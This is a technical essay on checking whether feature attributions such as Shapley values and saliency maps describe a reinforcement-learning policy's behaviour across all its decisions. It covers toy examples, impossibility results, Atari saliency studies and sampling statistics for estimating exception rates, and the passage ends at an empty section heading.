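# Checking whether a feature attribution holds across all of a policy's decisions

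## What a feature attribution says about a policy, and what an average leaves out

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards, a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes deterministic policies, which map each situation to one action, from stochastic ones, which map it to a probability distribution over actions. The policy usually receives the situation as a list of numbers called features, such as a vehicle's speed or its distance from a junction. A neural network often computes the policy, and a person can tell almost nothing from its learned weights about why a vehicle turned right.

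Feature attribution tries to explain a policy's decision by giving each feature a number for its contribution to one output, positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. These numbers are a local explanation because they concern a single decision. A global explanation summarises many decisions, typically by averaging, and is usually what people want when they ask how a policy works. A global explanation such as "it crosses when the gap in the traffic is long" can be right for most decisions but the opposite of what happens in a few.

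An average also depends on the decision distribution, which is the range of situations in which the policy has to decide, weighted by how often each occurs in the use under study. The same delivery robot faces different decision distributions in a quiet suburb and beside a ring road, so an average that summarises its behaviour fairly in the suburb may not do so beside the ring road. A policy that acts repeatedly also shapes its own distribution, since a right turn at one junction determines which junction comes next.

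### Shapley values

The best-known attribution method uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* introduces it with a model of apartment prices. The model predicts €300,000 for one apartment, against an average of €310,000 for all apartments. A nearby park contributes €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the second-floor location nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000. These contributions add up to −€10,000, the difference between the prediction and the average.

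To get such numbers, imagine that the features arrive one at a time, in random order. Each time a feature arrives, note how much the output changes. A feature's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. In symbols, for a set $F$ of $n$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

Here $C$ is any group of features that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(C)$ is the output when the policy has only the features in $C$ to go on. The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes on joining the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

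$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his division of credit is the only one that meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the output with every feature and the output with none (efficiency). Features that make the same difference to every group must get the same credit (symmetry), and a feature that never makes a difference must get zero (nullity). When games are added together, each feature's contributions must add too (linearity). *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) applies all four conditions to policies, with the probability of an action as the payoff. If a policy follows one rule with probability $\alpha$ and another the rest of the time, linearity makes a feature's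 contribution the weighted sum of its contributions under the two rules. A feature therefore scores zero if the rules are equally likely and its contributions under them are equal and opposite.

The time needed to calculate exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that most real problems need approximations, and they train separate models to predict the values. An attribution for a realistic policy is therefore generally an estimate with its own error.

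### Filling in the absent features

The formula leaves $v(C)$ open, and a good deal hangs on it. A trained policy expects all its inputs, so nobody can simply withhold one. The analyst has to put something in its place:

- a fixed reference value, such as zero or the feature's mean;
- values from other situations in the data, whatever the known features happen to be (marginal filling);
- values from those situations that share the known features (conditional filling).

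Marginal and conditional filling are by far the most common in practice, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). They give the same result when the features are independent but can differ otherwise. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of background data.

Even with a fixed reference, the attribution depends on which reference was chosen. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the function $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where it equals 1. Against a reference of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. Against (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, because it alone differs from the reference. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the output with its value at different references.

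### The road signs

Beechey and colleagues illustrate their framework with an autonomous vehicle that reads a road sign at each junction. The sign shows the distance to the destination and an arrow, which the vehicle follows. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Half of the vehicle's decisions happen at each junction, so its average probability of turning left is 0.5. Conditional filling uses that average as the probability that a vehicle that knows nothing about the sign would turn left.

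At the first junction, the policy turns left with probability 0. If the distance is added before the arrow, it lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0, because 10 miles always appears with a right arrow on this route. If the arrow is added first, the probability is already 0 and adding the distance changes nothing. The distance's attribution is the average of −0.5 and 0, which is −0.25. At the second junction, the same steps raise the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 1, so the distance's attribution is +0.25.

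The vehicle follows the arrow at both junctions. The two scores differ in sign because the probability of a left turn ends up below the 0.5 baseline at one junction and above it at the other. Someone who saw only these scores might suspect that the vehicle uses distance in opposite ways at the two junctions.

Marginal filling instead pairs the 10-mile reading with a left arrow half of the time, so the probability stays at 0.5 until the arrow arrives, and the distance scores zero at both junctions. If the question is what the vehicle responds to, zero looks like the better answer. But Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional filling because of a serious problem with marginal filling. It can query the policy about states that never occur, such as a left arrow with 10 miles to go, and the policy's behaviour in those states may mean nothing.

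### The sign of an attribution and the direction of an effect

Here, a feature's effect is the change in the policy's output when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. The effect's direction is whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. The sign of an attribution instead indicates whether the feature's current value puts the output above or below what the reference data would give.

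Even in a linear model, a feature's attribution can have the opposite sign from the effect of raising that feature. If a feature has weight $\beta$, its Shapley value under marginal filling is $\beta$ times the amount by which its current value exceeds its mean. With a positive weight, raising the feature always raises the output, yet every below-average value gets a negative attribution. In nonlinear models, changing the reference data can flip the attribution's sign even if the case being explained stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) works through the function $x_1 - x_2^2$ at $x_2 = 4$, where the slope in $x_2$ is −8. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is −3 if its reference values are spread evenly from 2 to 5, and +12 if they are spread evenly from 2 to 8.

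*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calculates how often a user would be wrong to infer the direction of a feature's effect from the sign of its attribution, for a very simple family of one-feature models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, and for reference data in which $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope between a quarter and half of the time. The result covers Shapley values and every other method that shares two of their properties (contributions that sum to the full difference, and additivity across features that do not interact). Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on standard datasets and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output. Shapley-based attributions did little better than chance. Plain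 gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images.

A change in an attribution's sign from one decision to the next is therefore weak evidence that the policy has changed its behaviour, though none of this makes the attributions wrong about what they measure.

### A robot at the kerb

A toy policy makes it possible to see a real reversal next to the attributions it produces. A delivery robot waits at the kerb and scores the option "cross the road" as

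$$f = 2gc.$$

The higher the score, the more readily it crosses. The feature $g$ is the gap to the next vehicle, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The feature $c$ is a marker, independent of $g$, that equals +1 in 95% of decisions and −1 in the other 5%.

Each extra unit of gap adds 2 to the score when the marker is +1 and subtracts 2 when it is −1. The average effect of the gap is 2(0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 per unit, although the effect is not 1.8 in any single decision. The obvious global explanation is that longer gaps make the robot more willing to cross, but in one decision in twenty they make it less willing. A decision for which the stated explanation fails is an exception, and an exception in which the effect has the opposite sign is a reversal. The reversals here are caused by an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

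A surrogate model, a simple model fitted to a policy's decisions to describe them, would give an analyst little warning. The best-fitting straight line in $g$ has a slope of 1.8 and accounts for 81% of the variance in the score.

Shapley values fare worse than one might expect. Because $g$ and $c$ are independent, marginal and conditional filling agree, and the two-feature formula gives $g(0.9 + c)$ for the gap and $g(c - 0.9)$ for the marker. Four cases show what happens:

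| Gap $g$ | Marker $c$ | Score $f$ | Attribution to gap | Attribution to marker | Effect of gap per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | +2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1.9 | −0.1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | −2 |

If we searched for reversals by looking for large negative attributions to the gap, we would pick out the second row, which is an ordinary decision with a short gap. In the true reversals, the gap's attribution is close to zero, and the marker gets nearly all of the attribution, positive or negative. If we replace the averages with a fixed reference of $g = 0$ and $c = +1$, the gap's attribution in those reversals is exactly zero, though its effect is still −2 per unit.

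Averaging the attributions hides even more. In *ReShap*, for example, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) run trained game-playing policies for 1,000 episodes, compute Shapley values for the states the policies visit, and plot the mean absolute value for each feature. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it discards their direction. For the robot, that average would rate the gap 9.5 times as important as the marker, without showing that the marker reverses the gap's effect. Some methods instead average separately by region, such as *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for parts of the input space where interactions matter less.

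A single local explanation also reveals little about decisions elsewhere. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other cases, beyond what the prediction reveals. They prove that Shapley explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and become informative once the user knows that the tree is shallow. Their negative results extend to any finite number of explanations. So an analyst who has inspected a hundred of the robot's decisions and found the gap helpful in all of them can't conclude anything about the next one without some assumption about how complicated the policy can be or how the hundred relate to the rest.

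Suppose, though, that the analyst does come across decisions in which a longer gap seems to count against crossing. There are three possible readings.

The reversal may be a second strategy, meaning that the policy decides differently under identifiable conditions relevant to its task. For example, the marker might be −1 when police have cleared the road for an emergency vehicle, so that an unusually long gap is a reason to stay put. The reversal may instead be a spurious sensitivity, a real response to something irrelevant to the task. The marker might encode the colour of the parcel label, which happened to go with cautious behaviour in the training data. Or the reversal may be an artefact of the attribution method, the fitted model or the sample, with no counterpart in the policy. A change of rule inferred from the road-sign scores would be an artefact.

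For the toy robot, the formula rules out an artefact because the score does fall as the gap grows whenever $c = -1$. The formula doesn't show whether the robot has a second strategy or a spurious sensitivity, because that depends on what $c$ represents on the street. With a neural network, the analyst has no such formula and needs further tests on the policy to distinguish between all three explanations.

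## Stating the explanation so that a single decision can contradict it

Before looking for exceptions, the analyst has to decide what would count as one. "The robot attends to the gap" doesn't help, because it is consistent with every row of the toy robot's table. The gap matters equally whether the marker is +1 or −1. An explanation can have exceptions only if it implies something about individual decisions that could turn out to be false.

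### A claim in five parts

A claim about a feature's effect becomes testable once it specifies:

- the feature, and what stays fixed while it changes;
- the direction, meaning which output rises or falls as the feature rises;
- a minimum size for the effect;
- the range of inputs that the claim covers;
- the share of exceptions that it tolerates.

For the robot, such a claim might read:

> When the standardized gap is between −2 and +1, lengthening it by one unit without changing the marker raises the crossing score by at least 1. At most 1% of decisions are exceptions.

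Checking it on one decision takes two evaluations of the policy, one with the actual gap and one with the longer gap:

$$f(g+1,\,c) - f(g,\,c) = 2(g+1)c - 2gc = 2c.$$

If the marker is +1, the score rises by 2 and the claim holds. If the gap is 1 and the marker is −1, the score falls from −2 to −4. That decision is both an exception and a reversal, and it alone refutes the first sentence of the claim if that sentence is read as a rule for every decision. Refuting the second sentence requires a count, and the number of decisions to include is a sampling question. For this robot the count would come to about 5%, so the claim fails.

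The direction of a feature's effect needs to be stated separately because a feature can be important without having a consistent direction. *φ-Table* (2025) shows this with an artificial response whose features have known roles. Ranking the features by mean absolute Shapley value put many with no consistent direction near the top, such as those with a symmetric effect. The minimum size stops a rise of 0.001 from counting as confirmation. The tolerance depends on how much harm an exception could do. A 10% tolerance would let the robot's claim pass despite all its reversals, which is hard to accept for a machine that walks into traffic.

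The range is the easiest part to abuse, because an analyst who narrows it after each failure can never be proved wrong. Adding "when the marker is +1" removes every exception and may well describe the policy better, but the narrowed claim is a new one and needs to be tested on new decisions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which concerns the internal workings of language models, argues for fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that misses its threshold has plainly failed.

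The words "with the marker unchanged" also matter. Recordings of the robot would show only how often it crosses when gaps happen to be long, and long gaps may go with slow vehicles or quiet streets. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that changing one would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence for one kind does not establish the next. The claim about the robot is of the third kind. Such claims are usually hard to verify, but this one is easy to check because the policy is a fixed function, so the analyst can give it the same situation again with a different gap.

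Some patterns don't appear in any single decision. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, imagine a music recommender that answers 10% of queries with the same song. Each choice is fine alone, and only the repetition is odd. They therefore define a behaviour by a number calculated from the whole policy, which in their examples is an average over a fixed set of observations. Their definition doesn't specify which number to use. For the robot, it could be the average effect, 1.8, or the exception rate, 0.05, but only the exception rate would reveal the reversals.

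### Explanations of game-playing agents

Research on game-playing agents has supplied many explanations that no decision could contradict. Much of this research relies on saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the screen to mark the areas that most influenced the agent's choice. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers that cited the original work on four types of saliency map, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the salient areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

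One of those three concerned Ms. Pac-Man. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their agent had memorized its routes, so they put an extra pellet next to a route from training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves. If it had turned aside to eat the pellet, that would have counted against the explanation. By contrast, one claim about the submarine game Seaquest is that the agent notices a diver it has "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not misunderstood.

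"Exploratory Not Explanatory" proposes a template for explanations based on saliency maps: a set of concepts X is salient, so the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. Its main example is Breakout, a game in which players can open a tunnel through a wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. Observers had noticed that the tunnel lights up on saliency maps and concluded that agents aim at it. In the template, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball there.

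This is much better than "the agent focuses on the tunnel" because it specifies what the agent should do. It still lacks a minimum size, a range and an allowed rate of exceptions. For instance, Atrey and colleagues expected saliency to be "nearly invariant" when they moved the tunnel, but they did not set in advance how large a change would refute the hypothesis.

### Changing the game

To test claims of this form, someone has to change the game, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so:

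| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | moving the player somewhere else |

Most saliency methods distort the screen by blurring or masking part of it. As with marginal filling, the game might never draw the resulting image. A fat-hand intervention changes more than the experimenter intended. For example, if someone lengthened the robot's gap by slowing the next vehicle, a change in the robot's decision might be due to the vehicle's speed. Atrey and colleagues preferred semantics-preserving interventions, so they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games with adjustable settings, to alter the game's state and let the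 game draw the new screen.

In Breakout, they shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel stayed intact, but its saliency weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location. This counts against the general explanation but is not decisive, because the experiment measured the tunnel's saliency and not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that aimed at every tunnel could in principle have produced the same maps.

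The second case study did measure what happened to the agent. In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 time steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward under all four changes, usually because it died early, so the policy did respond to the displayed score. But the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 for the frozen score to 0.274 for the resets.

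In Atrey and colleagues' detailed results, these correlations are significant for every intervention except the frozen score, although they describe them as insignificant for all but one. The discrepancy does little to weaken their conclusion, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variance. The p-values also match a sample of about 1,000 time steps, and successive steps of a game are far from independent, so the sizes of the correlations are better evidence here than their significance.

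The third case study tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, which would suggest that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Across 1,000 frames of play, one type of saliency map gave weak and inconsistent correlations with distance. Another gave correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so closer enemies were somewhat more salient. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the relationship largely disappeared. With the first type of map, no correlation exceeded 0.063 in magnitude. With the second, only the enemy with the most data had a significant correlation, of −0.126. The maps therefore give little support to the idea that nearness causes saliency. They don't show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies, and testing that would require moving an enemy and watching what the agent does.

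### Watching what the policy does

Saliency maps remain common. Saulières lists 32 works on them and only five that compute counterfactual states, which are altered situations in which the agent would act differently. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically make maps for a few moments of one agent's play and judge them by eye. But some later work measures the policy's behaviour instead of using maps.

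Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, alter Atari games and measure the agents' scores. In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from the paddle's position. Importance maps don't reveal this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. One variation exposes it by freezing the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent. Every type of agent did significantly worse across about thirty variations of 17 games. To check that the variations were not simply harder, Blüml and colleagues had 128 people play a selection of them. A lower score is good evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't identify the decisions that went wrong.

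*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) identifies individual decisions. Its method applies to policies that choose one action in each state, where a state is a short list of discrete variables. Starting from the decision to be explained, the program changes one variable by one step and checks which action the policy chooses. It repeats this from each state where the action stays the same, until it has found all such states connected to the first. These states form the decision's robustness region, and the nearest states with a different action are its minimal counterfactuals. The results are exact because the program queries the policy itself rather than a surrogate.

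In a small taxi game, a fully trained policy's decision to pick up a passenger had a robustness region of just three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. In another state, where the taxi should drive south, the policy wrongly chose north halfway through training, and the region contained one state. By the end of training, the policy chose south and the region had grown to 125 states. A counterexample in any searched state would refute a claim such as "it drives south wherever the passenger is."

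An exhaustive search takes a lot of computation when the regions are large, and it needs variables that a person can interpret, which raw pixels are not. It also checks states that may never occur in play. For example, only 404 of the taxi game's 500 states are reachable. A counterexample from one of the other 96 would refute a claim about all states, but not a claim about the decisions the taxi faces. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have so far been limited to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

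### Why attributions cannot settle the claim

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for flexible models, no way of reading the direction of an effect from a feature's attribution is reliably better than guessing, so attributions can't replace such queries. Their simple one-feature models also give reason to doubt these readings.

They treat the problem as a hypothesis test. A user sees the attributions for one case and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour nearby, for example that the output rises with the feature (the null hypothesis) or that it falls (the alternative). The test can be any rule that turns attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the least favourable model. A user who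 ignores the attributions and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on the attributions can do better:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

The result applies to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness, which is Shapley's efficiency condition, means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average over the reference data. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Shapley values with marginal filling, the usual version in the software package SHAP, meet both conditions. Integrated gradients also meets them for suitably smooth models. This method follows a straight line from a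 reference input to the case and adds up the slope of the output along the way.

There are also two assumptions about the setting. Some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be able to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

A small example conveys the idea of the proof. Suppose that a model has one feature, the case is at $x = 3$, and the reference is fixed at 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal $f(3) - f(0)$. Consider two models:

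- Model A equals $x - 3$ between 2 and 4, so it rises. Below 2 it stays flat at −1.
- Model B equals $3 - x$ between 2 and 4, so it falls. Below 2 it follows a straight line from 1 at $x = 2$ to −1 at $x = 0$.

Both models equal 0 at the case and −1 at the reference, so the feature's attribution is +1 in both. Any rule based on that attribution must treat the models alike, although raising the feature has opposite effects in them. We could give both models any other attribution by changing their value at the reference. The general proof sets the attribution for a distribution of reference data by adjusting the slope outside the neighbourhood. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model's output need not depend on the others.

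This worst-case result doesn't establish how often trained policies resemble models A and B, so the experiments with trained networks matter too. The proof also leaves out conditional filling, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) covers conditional filling but addresses a different problem, which is that equally accurate models can rank two correlated, equally important features in opposite orders.

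The direction of a feature's effect can still be determined despite the theorems. If the model is linear, the attributions determine its behaviour. If the question concerns a small enough change, the gradient answers it correctly. If the question is well defined, the analyst can answer it by evaluating the model directly. Completeness also gives the direction, because with a fixed reference the sum of all the attributions changes by exactly the feature's effect when the feature increases. But this requires calculating two full sets of attributions, and evaluating the policy twice gives the same answer more directly.

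Direct queries require many evaluations when the question is broad. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a change of up to 5% in any combination of ten features can move the output by 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 random evaluations would detect such a sensitivity roughly nine times out of ten. More would be needed if the sensitive spot lies in a corner of the range, where random sampling is about a thousand times less likely to hit it. With a single feature, eleven evaluations are enough wherever the spot lies. Testing the robot's claim takes only two evaluations per decision because the claim fixes both the feature and the size of the change.

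A query can mislead if its input is unlike the data the policy was meant for. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of an image network by hand so that they knew exactly which pixels mattered. They then made the network behave unpredictably on colours outside its intended data, as trained networks often do. One standard way to evaluate attribution methods is to insert pixels in order of their attributions and watch the output. The correlation between this test's ranking of the methods and the true ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.02 when the unpredictable behaviour was added. For a similar reason, the robot's claim covers gaps only up to +1, so that the lengthened gap never exceeds +2, which still occurs in ordinary traffic.

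## Choosing the decisions to test, and how many

The claim about the robot allows exceptions in up to 1% of decisions, so checking it means testing a sample of decisions. The sample comes from a pool that statisticians call the sampling frame. A situation missing from the frame can't appear in the sample, however large the sample is.

### Where the decisions come from

Training data is usually the easiest source of decisions to obtain, but it contains few of the situations that were rare in training and are common in use. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a system may meet far more inputs in use than in training, and that a change in conditions can make rare inputs common. Training data can also be surprisingly narrow. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used a collection of sentences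 in which one person gives another an object. The collection includes only eight objects, so drawing more samples from it can't show what happens with any other object.

Logs of the robot at work come closer to the decisions that matter. They leave out anything that didn't happen during the recording, such as snow in a summer log, and any streets the operators avoided. If the policy has changed since, the log also reflects the old version's routes. If a log lacks the marker, the analyst can't replay a decision with a longer gap, because the policy needs both inputs.

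Simulated episodes, each a complete run of the task, avoid these gaps in the record. The analyst can generate as many as needed and change one feature at a time. But simulated episodes can't test situations that the simulator's designers left out. If the marker is −1 when police have cleared the road, and the simulator has no police, the claim about the robot will pass every simulated test.

Some analysts look only at states where the decision is in doubt, since a small change there could tip it. One measure of doubt is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A related measure concerns the stakes. It uses Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

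$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists both measures as ways to find critical states. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, described in *From Actions to Words* (2025), summarizes an agent's behaviour by running simulations and keeping the states with the largest $I(s)$ and the steps around them.

Sampling only states where the policy is unsure leaves out every confident decision, including any in which the policy follows a different rule. High-stakes states may not be typical either. In the Pac-Man examples in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they were right next to food or fairly close to a ghost, so a sample chosen this way would leave out much of the maze. Both kinds of sample can help find exceptions, but they can't show how common exceptions are overall. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, gives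 most low-stakes states no chance of selection, and no later adjustment can correct for that. To estimate how often exceptions occur, it is better to start from records of actual use and simulate the conditions missing from them.

### Sampling rare conditions more heavily

Even with a good frame, a random sample contains few decisions from rare conditions. Among 200 random decisions by the robot, the marker would be −1 in about ten. An analyst who already suspects that the marker matters can instead use stratified sampling, drawing 100 decisions with each marker value and then weighting the two results by how often each value occurs.

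Suppose that, for a less extreme robot, the claim fails in 2 of the 100 decisions with a marker of +1 and in 40 of the 100 with a marker of −1. The estimated exception rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.039.$$

Without the weights, the estimate would be 42 out of 200, or 21%, more than five times too high. The estimate for the rare condition alone has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 15 if the analyst had only ten such decisions. The standard error of the overall rate is about 1.4 points under either plan, so the more precise estimate for the rare condition comes with almost no loss of precision in the overall rate.

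Equal sampling can make the estimate of the overall rate less precise. If exceptions occurred in 2% of decisions regardless of the marker, it would raise the standard error from 1.0 to 1.3 points, because half of the sample would go to a condition that makes up 5% of decisions. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains that stratified sampling improves precision when the outcome varies little within groups compared with between groups. Equal sampling makes most sense when the analyst wants to study the rare condition itself or expects exceptions to be concentrated there.

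### How many decisions

If exceptions occur at a rate $p$ and the decisions are independent, a random sample of $n$ decisions misses all the exceptions with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a 5% rate, fifty decisions miss them with probability $0.95^{50} = 0.077$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the sample needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Exception rate | Chance that 50 decisions miss every exception | Decisions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
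|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

The same equation gives an upper 95% limit on the exception rate when a sample contains no exceptions. The limit is the rate at which such a sample would have a 5% probability. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives it as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 0.99% for 300 decisions. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, the limit is roughly $3/n$. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use this shortcut, called the rule of three, when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect.

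A sample of 299 decisions with no exceptions would therefore support the claim that at most 1% are exceptions. But a policy with a true exception rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time. A larger sample that allows one exception in 473 decisions, or five in 1,049, gives the same protection against a rate above 1%, and the policy with a 0.5% rate would pass 32% and 57% of the time, respectively. The analyst should choose the plan in advance, because extending the sample only after a failure gives the claim another chance to pass.

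These limits apply to simple random samples. If the analyst drew 100 decisions with each marker value and found no exceptions, the upper limit on the robot's overall rate would be 2.8%, compared with 1.5% for 200 random decisions.

### Decisions from the same episode

The calculations also assume that decisions are independent, but decisions within an episode rarely are. The robot encounters the same street, weather and traffic from one minute to the next. If the marker encodes the colour of the parcel label, it stays the same for the whole delivery.

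The within-episode correlation $\rho$ describes how much more alike two decisions are when they come from the same episode. It is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions from different episodes, and 1 if all decisions in an episode have the same outcome. With $b$ decisions per episode, the variance of an estimated rate is larger than it would be for independent decisions by a factor called the design effect:

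$$D = 1 + (b-1)\rho.$$

If a test uses 60 episodes of 50 decisions each, and decisions within an episode have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.2 = 10.8$. The 3,000 decisions then carry about as much information as $3{,}000/10.8 = 278$ independent ones. If none of them is an exception, the upper limit on the exception rate is about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent decisions.

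Longer episodes hardly help. With 60 episodes and this correlation, the equivalent number of independent decisions cannot exceed $60/0.2 = 300$, however long the episodes are. Testing all 50 decisions per episode gives 278, while testing only ten gives 214, which is 77% of the information for a fifth of the work. Testing more episodes is usually a better use of the effort. Uneven episode lengths lower the equivalent number somewhat. Under Stevenson's formula for groups of different sizes, the 278 falls to about 226 if the lengths still average 50 but have a standard deviation of 25.

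The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2 in practice, but it covers groups of students, and a robot's successive decisions could be much more alike. For the parcel label, the correlation is 1, so the 3,000 decisions from 60 episodes count as only 60 observations. If 1% of deliveries had the label that reverses the gap's effect, a sample of 60 deliveries would miss it 55% of the time. An analyst who treated the 3,000 decisions as independent would think missing it was practically impossible.

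When the sample does contain exceptions, the analyst can estimate the dependence from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models whose questions come in related groups. For the robot, let $e_c$ be the number of exceptions in episode $c$, $b_c$ the number of decisions in that episode, and $\hat{p}$ the exception rate among all $n$ decisions. In a large sample, Miller's formula then amounts to

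$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(e_c - b_c\,\hat{p}\right)^2}.$$

Each bracket compares an episode's exceptions with the number expected at the overall rate. If exceptions cluster in certain episodes, these differences are large, and the clustered standard error exceeds the ordinary one, which assumes independent decisions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Independent questions would give the same error with only about a ninth as many.

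Another option is the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups rather than individual answers, and the same approach works for episodes. Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the standard minimum for clustered standard errors, which are too small when there are few groups.

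Neither method works on a sample without exceptions, because every $e_c$ and the standard error are then 0, and the data contain no information about the correlation. The safe approach is to count episodes instead. If 60 independent episodes contain no exceptions, the upper 95% limit on the share of episodes with any exception is 4.9%. When episodes are equally long, the share of decisions that are exceptions can't exceed the share of episodes with any exception, so the same limit applies to decisions, whatever the correlation. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 independent episodes without exceptions.

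### Bounding the size of the error

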